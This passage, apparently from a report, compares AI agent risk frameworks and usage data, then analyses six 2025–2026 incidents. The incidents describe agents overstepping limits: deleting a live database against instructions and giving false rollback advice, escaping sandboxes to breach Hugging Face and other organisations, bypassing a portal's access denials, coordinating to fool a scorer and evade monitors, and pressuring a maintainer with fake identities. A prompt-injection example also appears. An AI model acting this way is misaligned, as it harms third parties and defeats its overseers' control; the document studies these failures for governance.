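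In the calendar example, AWS rates the assistant's agency as limited in Scope 2, where it sends an invitation after the user agrees, and as high in Scope 3, where it sends the same invitation without asking. The assistant has the same permission to edit the calendar in both cases, so the difference in agency ratings reflects its autonomy. In practice, the matrix matches the rigour of controls to a system's autonomy level, which is how AWS describes it elsewhere.

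Huang objects that the scopes merge read and write access with autonomy. They don't clearly separate a read-only agent that runs continuously from one that can change data but must ask each time, even though the two pose different risks. He proposes a grid with three kinds of access (read-only, write-only, and both) and three levels of autonomy. Confusingly, he labels the autonomy axis "agency", the word AWS uses for the other dimension.

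Huang also rejects the name "no agency" for read-only systems, because such an agent still chooses which data to look up and how to combine them. He describes a fraud monitor that analyses millions of transactions a day but can't block any. It could still leak customers' data or let an attacker map the company's systems, so he limits it to 100,000 queries an hour and sets an alert for any session that touches more than 50,000 customer records.

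His grid solves the merged-axis problem, but the kind of access is only a rough measure of authority. The payments agent reads invoices and makes payments in all four settings, so it has read/write access whether its limit is $500 or $200,000. The fraud monitor has the narrowest kind of access but over an enormous amount of data, so one could reasonably call its authority low or high.

*The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) describes a scheme from Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems. The original 2024 version rated the user's intent, from benevolent to hostile, and the system's responsibility, from minor to catastrophic. Responsibility is fairly close to authority. Rating intent separately is useful because the person who approves an agent's actions may be the one who wants the harm.

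The newer version adds a third axis, model agency, which runs from tools to agents to collectives of agents. This axis again mixes autonomy with authority. Campbell and Siegel count a model as an agent instead of a tool once it has a web browser and a code interpreter, whether or not a person approves what it does with them. But even a tool, the lowest level of agency, can move money. In their example, a bank's internal tool reviews transactions and drafts messages for customers, and a malicious entry in a support ticket causes it to transfer funds.

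*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adds the most axes. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so that low scores on other dimensions can't offset a severe risk.

Because of this caution, ARC hardly separates one agent from another. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent as an illustration, and four land in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Even an assistant that answers questions about internal documents reaches the middle tier, because it remembers the conversation and the documents are confidential.

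One of these illustrative scores also looks wrong. The framework describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and its scoring guide assigns a 3 to "full transaction execution authority". Yet the example gives them a 1, the rating for agents that only read or advise. Correcting this score would move transaction agents from the middle tier to the highest. Liu and colleagues admit that users may interpret the scoring guide differently, and their own example suggests that detailed definitions don't fully prevent this.

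### Scores that multiply ratings

Huang scores each agent on his grid by multiplying its points for access by its points for autonomy. Read-only access gets 1 point, write-only 2 and read/write 3, while autonomy gets 1 to 3. The fraud monitor scores 3 (1 × 3), the same as an agent with read/write access that needs approval for nearly everything (3 × 1), although Huang's main objection to the AWS scopes was that they blur such cases together. A write-only agent that needs approval scores 2, less than the monitor, although Huang argues in the same article that the monitor is safer because it can't change anything.

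The ratings are ordinal, so they rank the options without measuring the gaps between them. Nothing shows that read/write access is three times as dangerous as read-only access. Giving read/write access 5 points instead of 3 would keep the three kinds of access in the same order. But the read/write agent that needs approval would rise from 3 to 5 and overtake a write-only agent with medium autonomy, which scores 2 × 2 = 4. The ranking of agents therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The expected-loss formula avoids this problem because a number twice as large represents twice the probability or twice the dollars.

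*Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks that run many connected agents, uses a more elaborate score. It rates potential impact (I) from 1 to 10 and autonomy (A) from 1, where every action needs approval, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. It also adds up points for the severity of the agent's tools (T), to a maximum of 20. The risk score is:

**R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T**

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go in the top tier, and agents below 15.2 go in the bottom one.

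This score counts autonomy twice because of the benchmark at the top of its impact scale. Impact is defined as the most harm a wrong output could do, regardless of autonomy. But the benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", and the benchmark for 5 is a recommendation to a human who makes the decision. Removing the human can therefore raise impact from 5 to 10 as well as autonomy from 1 to 5. The product then rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, although the change in autonomy alone would raise it only fivefold. Authority is also counted twice, since write access raises both the impact rating and the tool points.

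Low autonomy causes a worse problem. With an autonomy of 1, an agent's highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is below 15.2. An agent that needs approval for every action therefore always falls in the bottom tier, however much money it can move. The paper requires tests for prompt injection in the top tier, but only a check on the distribution of outputs in the bottom one. The payments agent with a clerk and a $200,000 limit could be deployed without the prompt-injection tests, even though a clerk is likely to miss a fault like a forged invoice.

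The paper's simulation of 17 agents doesn't reveal this problem because the agents' impact and autonomy rise together. Every agent with an autonomy of 5 has an impact of 9 or 10, and every agent with an autonomy of 1 has an impact of 2.

The table's last four columns give the payments agent's AWS scope, Huang's score out of 9, the ARC tier and the *Recursive Governance* tier. The unattended agent is in Scope 4 because it starts work whenever an invoice arrives. The *Recursive Governance* tiers assume an impact of 2 at the low limit and 10 at the high one. The expected losses come from the earlier example, which uses invented fault rates.

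| Payments agent | Expected loss a month | Scope | Score out of 9 | Twelve-dimension tier | Impact-and-autonomy tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves, $500 limit | $200 | 2 | 3 | Highest | Lowest |
| No approval, $500 limit | $1,000 | 4 | 9 | Highest | Lowest |
| Clerk approves, $200,000 limit | $80,000 | 2 | 3 | Highest | Lowest |
| No approval, $200,000 limit | $400,000 | 4 | 9 | Highest | Highest |

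The expected loss in the third setting is 80 times that in the second, but none of the schemes ranks the third as riskier. The AWS scope and Huang's score change with the approval step but not with the limit, so they rank the unattended $500 agent as riskier than the supervised $200,000 one. ARC puts every setting in the highest tier because the agent can execute payments. *Recursive Governance* correctly identifies the worst setting but treats an expected loss of $80,000 like one of $200.

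### Cut-offs, mixed agents and missing factors

The quadrants sort the four settings sensibly, but the settings were chosen to be far apart. The $10,000 cut-off puts an agent with a limit of $9,900 and one with a limit of $10,100 in different quadrants, although their risk is nearly the same. It also puts the $10,100 agent in the same quadrant as one that can pay $200,000.

Because of problems like this, Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that regulators and companies should measure AI systems on continuous dimensions, then sort them into categories with adjustable cut-offs. They model this on credit scoring, where a bank gives every borrower a score and raises or lowers the score it requires as the economy changes. They propose three dimensions: who makes the decision, how far the system runs without intervention, and who is responsible for the outcome. They call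 the first "decision authority", meaning whether the human or the machine has the final say. This differs from authority as a set of permissions.

Engin and Hand's strongest argument is that a system can become more autonomous in practice while its label stays the same. They cite credit-scoring tools that lenders introduced as decision support, but that came to make the decisions as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. The same could happen with the payments agent. If the clerk accepts everything, the agent still has an approval step and still counts as low autonomy, even though nobody is really deciding what to approve.

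They suggest that hospitals track how often doctors override a diagnostic system, and a company could track the clerk's refusals in the same way. But a falling refusal rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the clerk may have stopped checking its work.

Continuous measurement has drawbacks too. Engin and Hand warn that categories which change too often leave people unsure what the rules are, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to measure a system's position on their dimensions. A company can use a payment limit directly as a continuous measure of authority, but access to medical records has no natural unit.

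Many agents also fall into more than one quadrant. Huang's server agent has high autonomy and low authority on test systems, which it changes freely, but low autonomy and high authority on live systems, where it asks first. A company can handle this by keeping a table with a row for each workflow and setting a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. When a single command combines two kinds, such as changing a supplier's record and emailing the supplier, the stricter level should apply.

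Even this finer sorting can miss risks that come from combinations of permissions. Reading a customer file and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can send the file to a stranger. Huang makes a similar point about attacks in which an agent uses read access to find a weakness and write access to exploit it. Somebody therefore has to review the whole list of permissions as well as each row.

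Agents in the same quadrant can differ in whether their actions are reversible. Huang's grid classifies an agent that suspends accounts and one that deletes them as having the same write access. *Recursive Governance* handles this difference better by assigning 2.5 points to a tool that makes reversible changes and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes.

Exposure to untrusted input also affects risk. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent that reads the open web is more likely to meet hidden instructions. Two payments agents with the same limit and no approval requirement share a quadrant, but a fraudster can reach one that accepts invoices by email from anyone much more easily than one that takes them only from a portal for approved suppliers.

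Duration is the hardest of these factors to separate from the two axes. The unattended agent with the $500 limit has low authority only because the rule is based on single payments rather than their total. A better rule would use the most the agent could spend before somebody next checks its work. With a daily cap of $10,000, that is $10,000 if the checks are daily and about $300,000 if they are monthly. The authority rating would then depend partly on oversight, so even carefully chosen axes are not fully independent.

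### Reading the dimensions from code and tools

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested whether people can rate an agent from its source code without running it. Rating from code costs less than a live test and can't cause an accident. They studied AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, and scored applications on five attributes, each at one of three levels. Two attributes describe impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three describe oversight: how the software directs the agents' interactions, whether it consults a human, and whether users can see what it does.

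Much of the scoring depends on finding particular settings. One controls whether an AutoGen agent seeks human input always, only at the end, or never. An agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, so it can run unattended even though it looks supervised in the code. Another setting keeps the code that an agent runs inside a sealed container, so that the code can't alter the host computer.

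Cihon and colleagues call their whole scale autonomy, but its impact half is closer to authority, so the scores show roughly where applications fall in the quadrants. Of the ten applications they rated, eight reached the highest level for actions, seven for environment and seven for lack of human input. Five reached the highest level on all three. GPT-Academic reached the highest level for actions and environment but always consulted the user, which corresponds roughly to low autonomy with high authority. These proportions don't describe agents in general, because the applications were prominent and several are platforms on which users build their own agents.

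Three researchers scored each application. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 overall, 0.65 for human input, and only 0.30 for actions. Authority was harder to read from the code than autonomy because developers can add custom tools anywhere in the code, whereas the approval step is usually a single setting. This is a problem for a company that wants to rate both by inspection.

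Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An automated classifier sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in sixteen months. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

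Stein also rated the stakes, using a US database that scores occupations by the consequences of their decisions. Most tools that take actions support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Because the rating is based on the occupation, a payment tool with a $500 limit would get the same rating as one with a $200,000 limit.

These figures are good evidence that agents' potential authority is growing across many providers. But they measure downloads, and a developer may never use a downloaded tool or may give it very narrow permissions. They also don't show which quadrant an agent belongs in because, as Stein explains, an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools.

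### What Anthropic's usage data show

The best available data on real deployments come from Anthropic, which drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface for developers. Its own model, Claude, rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means that nothing bad would follow from an error, and a 10 means that an error could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means that it works independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. It published these examples from the extremes:

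| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Disguised theft of credentials in security tests | 3.3 | 8.3 |
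| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email for urgent business messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checking system health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied widely. Anthropic describes the quadrant with higher risk and higher autonomy as "sparsely populated but not empty". How sparse it looks depends on the cut-offs. With both set at 5.5, the middle of each scale, the backdoor cluster is the only one in the table that falls in that quadrant. Lowering them to 3 for risk and 5 for autonomy adds the credential theft and fire emergency clusters. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing actions, so no cut-off is clearly the right one.

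The sample may overstate the danger in that quadrant, because Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters are security tests. It could also understate how many kinds of deployment fall there, because Anthropic excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, and that filter would remove unusual agents with wide powers.

A larger problem is that the risk score doesn't measure an agent's authority. Cryptocurrency trading scores only 2.2 for risk, although it spends money and may be irreversible. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and the score doesn't show how much the agent could have spent. Tool calls show only the authority an agent uses. The payments agent with a $200,000 limit would make mostly low-risk calls if most of its invoices were for $400, and its full authority might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

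About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The action appeared irreversible in 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. If 73% is an upper limit, at least 27% of the calls had no human involved. Being involved "in some way" also requires much less than approving the action.

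Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Complexity isn't the same as authority, though, since an agent can write a compiler with access to only one folder.

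Anthropic studied autonomy more closely using data from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and stop.

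Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people learning to change the settings. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

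Users also interrupt Claude Code for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of the stops it initiated were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

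Anthropic's broadest claim is that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

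Anthropic also cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, in which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the gap between these figures isn't the size of the overhang, because the five hours measure how long a human would need and the 45 seconds measure how long the agent ran.

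The evidence makes some overhang likely in programming, where people can test the output before using it. It doesn't show that agents with wide authority could safely have more autonomy. The METR test had no real-world consequences, and a 50% success rate would be disastrous for an agent that makes large payments. The trend also wasn't steady. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled.

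The study covers a single provider, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls in its sample. Anthropic couldn't link calls into sessions, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts hundreds of times, while one that makes a single large payment counts once. A customer might also review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe, which would make the agent look more autonomous than it is.

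Later data fill only some of these gaps. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These data add to the record on programming but don't cover agents that handle payments or medical records. Stein's data cover many providers and industries but don't record who approves what. A company can learn more about its own agents by comparing their permission settings with its approval logs.

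## What do incidents show about agents that had both?

Incidents show how agents with high autonomy and wide authority cause harm, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. In all six, the agent acted without human approval. In the four that began as laboratory tests, it also acted on outside systems or people, which nobody had intended.

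Restricting the agent's access would have prevented the harm in most of these cases. Requiring human approval would have been less reliable, because some of the people in charge were wrong about what their agents could access.

| Case | What the agent was given | What it reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit coding agent, July 2025 | Write access to a customer's app and its live database | Deleted the database | The customer noticed and restored the data |
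| A customer's agent, reported August 2026 | A request from its user | Another customer's place on a waiting list | Nothing, and the agent couldn't reverse it |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sealed test machines and a store of software packages | 41 production servers and four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Anthropic models under test, from April 2026 | A fictional target, on machines wrongly left open to the internet | Real systems at three organisations | One model stopped by itself; no person is known to have stepped in |
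| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | A research question and access to the web | Non-public files and an internal server | No known intervention; OpenAI found the breach 54 days later |
| UK government test, July 2026 | A simulated network to attack, with open internet access | Real developers and an open-source project | A developer refused the code, and the testers ended the runs |

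### Two agents in ordinary use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

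Lemkin had told the agent to act with low autonomy, but nothing in the system made it wait, just as nothing enforced the approval rule in the simulated software release that Ying and colleagues tested. An enforced approval step for deletions would probably have saved the database. Denying the agent write access to live data would probably have saved it too, and would have slowed the agent less, because it could still have worked at full speed on a copy. The case also shows a weakness in relying on reversibility. The data were recoverable all along, but Lemkin's main source of advice on recovering them was the agent that had deleted them.

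The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, published a smaller case in August 2026. An AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list, which achieved what its user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026). ASD connects the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

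Requiring approval might have prevented this, if the request had told the user that someone else would lose their place. The user would have found it harder to narrow the agent's authority, because the business that ran the list decided who could change it. One customer's agent should never have been able to remove another customer. An agent's effective authority can therefore depend on the security of systems that its owner doesn't control.

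The loss also fell on a stranger. This agent would get a low rating under a rule that rates authority by the worst harm an action could do to the agent's *owner*, since its owner lost nothing. ASD advises individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but joining a waiting list could easily seem like such a task.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The largest of the six incidents began with a routine evaluation. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that it had meant to isolate from the internet got out on July 8, 2026. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

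The agents were given little authority. Each had a sealed test machine and could install software packages from an internal store. They used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that other people had exposed. They then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

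The agents had very high autonomy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for the evaluation. With that many agents, nobody could have approved their actions one at a time.

People had chances to stop the whole evaluation. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the package store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

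If OpenAI had halted the evaluation on June 27 and kept it halted until it understood what the agents were doing, the July attack would almost certainly not have happened. The company had an alert, a person on call and the ability to switch the agents off, but it lacked someone who understood how serious the alert was. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet grasp the significance of the messages the agents were sending one another.

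Reducing the agents' authority would have been a more dependable remedy, but only if the reduction was drastic enough. After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI removed a credential that all the agents shared and blocked the known weak points in the package store. The agents found another flaw within days. OpenAI later removed the store from that environment. Doing so earlier would have closed the agents' main route to the internet.

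In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. These results are encouraging for customers, but they come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from METR's investigation.

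### Misconfigured tests and a government portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In every case, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

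Three models were involved, each in a different scenario:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to reach more of that company's systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
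- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Cutting off the internet would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models believed. This was what Anthropic thought it had done.

Requiring approval is less certain to have helped here. Anthropic's staff and their partner both believed the machines were sealed, so a reviewer would have had the same reason as the model to mistake a real company for a fictional one. A reviewer might still have stopped the malicious software. To publish it, Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free way to open the accounts it needed. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

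The research model decided to stop, and this is the only one of the six cases in which an agent's own judgement limited the damage. Anthropic cautiously notes that this model was the newest of the three, which would fit a pattern of newer models behaving better. But each model faced a different scenario with different clues, so we can't tell whether the model or the situation explains the difference.

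In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an agent the much more ordinary job of finding information about public spending on medicines, as part of an internal evaluation. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on June 18 a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, denied some of the agent's requests. The agent got round the restriction, viewed files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

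OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, by email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. He complained about the delay, but he also said that investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government as well.

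The agent couldn't have done its task without web access, but it didn't need to write to anyone's server. Limiting it to reading pages might have stopped it from writing, though perhaps not from reading hidden files. How the agent got in is not public, so any firmer answer would be a guess.

The refusal was also a good point at which to require human approval. An agent that must stop and ask whenever a system denies it access would interrupt people fairly rarely, and would do so when it is about to exceed its authority. The software around the model would have to detect the refusal, because an agent trying to finish its task might not report it.

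### A test that counted the runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026. Unlike most organisations that disclose incidents, it published how many times it had run the same kind of test. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cyber-security challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous activity.

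In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

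All seven models had the same kind of task and the same open access to the internet, so the gap probably reflects the models themselves rather than differences in authority. The exact rates are much less certain, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Even if the runs had been independent, zero out of 44 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

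In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

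The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28 because of unusual data leaving its systems, and ended all the runs within an hour. Live monitoring of the evaluation could have caught the activity much sooner. Narrower internet access would have helped more, since an agent that can only download tools from a short list of sites can't write to strangers. AISI already used such controls in its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

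Instructions might have helped too. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed their training made this unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the intended limits. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents overstepped even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

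The 8% rate can't be applied to a company's payments agent, because that agent isn't trying to break into networks and its developer's filters would normally be on. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

### Where autonomy and authority are not enough

The payments example assumes that the company sets a limit and the bank enforces it. In the laboratory cases, the agents got past the limits or nobody had set any. When an agent can get past a limit, its effective authority depends partly on its capability. So two agents with the same permissions may pose very different risks, and switching to a more capable model can widen an agent's authority without anyone changing its permissions.

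The expected-loss formula can account for this only if the company tests how well its limits hold against the particular model. AISI's experience suggests that the company would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

A model's persistence also matters. OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company found that agents were more likely to join the unsanctioned activity when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. This is some of the most direct evidence that longer unattended work makes faults more likely, although harder tasks tend to take longer, so the effects of difficulty and duration are hard to separate.

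The pressure on the open-source maintainer raises a different problem. Mythos 5 had no permission to change the project, but it didn't need any if it could persuade someone who did. Shavit and colleagues had described this possibility in the abstract, and AISI says it had never before observed an agent attempt it on real people. The project already required human approval, and that check worked because the maintainer refused. But the agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle to its goal. Its fake identities were meant to make one request look like the opinion of several people, which would weaken any check that counts endorsements. One refusal is little evidence of how often such pressure would succeed on a tired or less careful reviewer.

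Groups of agents complicate the account further. METR found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found working credentials, it posted them for the rest, so each agent's effective authority came to include whatever any of the others had found. Saltzer and Schroeder's term "propagation" describes this well, although nobody had designed it.

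The agents also did things together that METR believes even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help the others. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined the attack, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Rating each agent separately, as all the published schemes do, would have missed most of this risk.

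OpenAI's agents may have cooperated elsewhere too. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a mostly dormant German programming wiki, using it to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages, an agent posted a workaround for the others. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove where they all came from.

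Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one, but it may still be possible. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12 after many runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. However, agents' access can outlast them. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of the package store. Whoever switches agents off therefore also needs to search for every account and credential the agents created.

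### What incident reports cannot show

Which incidents we know about depends on who was looking. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, and Anthropic began its review two days later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. On August 4, AISI published its findings and another testing organisation disclosed further cases, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. OpenAI found the Medicare breach a week later, while looking for other misbehaviour.

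Disclosures therefore rose in the summer of 2026 partly because organisations searched for past incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the Medicare breach from June. These organisations were also unusual in keeping complete transcripts of what their agents do. A company without such records might never learn that its agent had read files it shouldn't have, and one that did learn might prefer to say nothing. Testing laboratories are probably over-represented among the known cases, partly for this reason and partly because they run agents with the safeguards off. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

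A list of incidents leaves out the deployments in which nothing went wrong. If nine out of ten known incidents involved highly autonomous agents, this would be alarming if such agents were rare, but it would not be evidence of extra risk if they made up nine-tenths of all agents. Only two of the six cases include a count of runs, and their rates are very different. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful access to real systems, across many kinds of test in which internet access was possible but often not available. Both figures are correct for what they measure, but neither is a general rate of misbehaviour.

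The number of entries in a public database can differ from the number of incidents. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it automatically. It lists Anthropic's three breaches twice, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so counting entries would give two incidents where Anthropic counts three.

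The causes of an incident can be disputed even when the facts are clear. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's goals match what people want. That description fits the open internet connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behavior less well, because the model continued after identifying its target as real.

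OpenAI and METR also differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal the answers to the tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the motive if OpenAI is right, but not if METR is.

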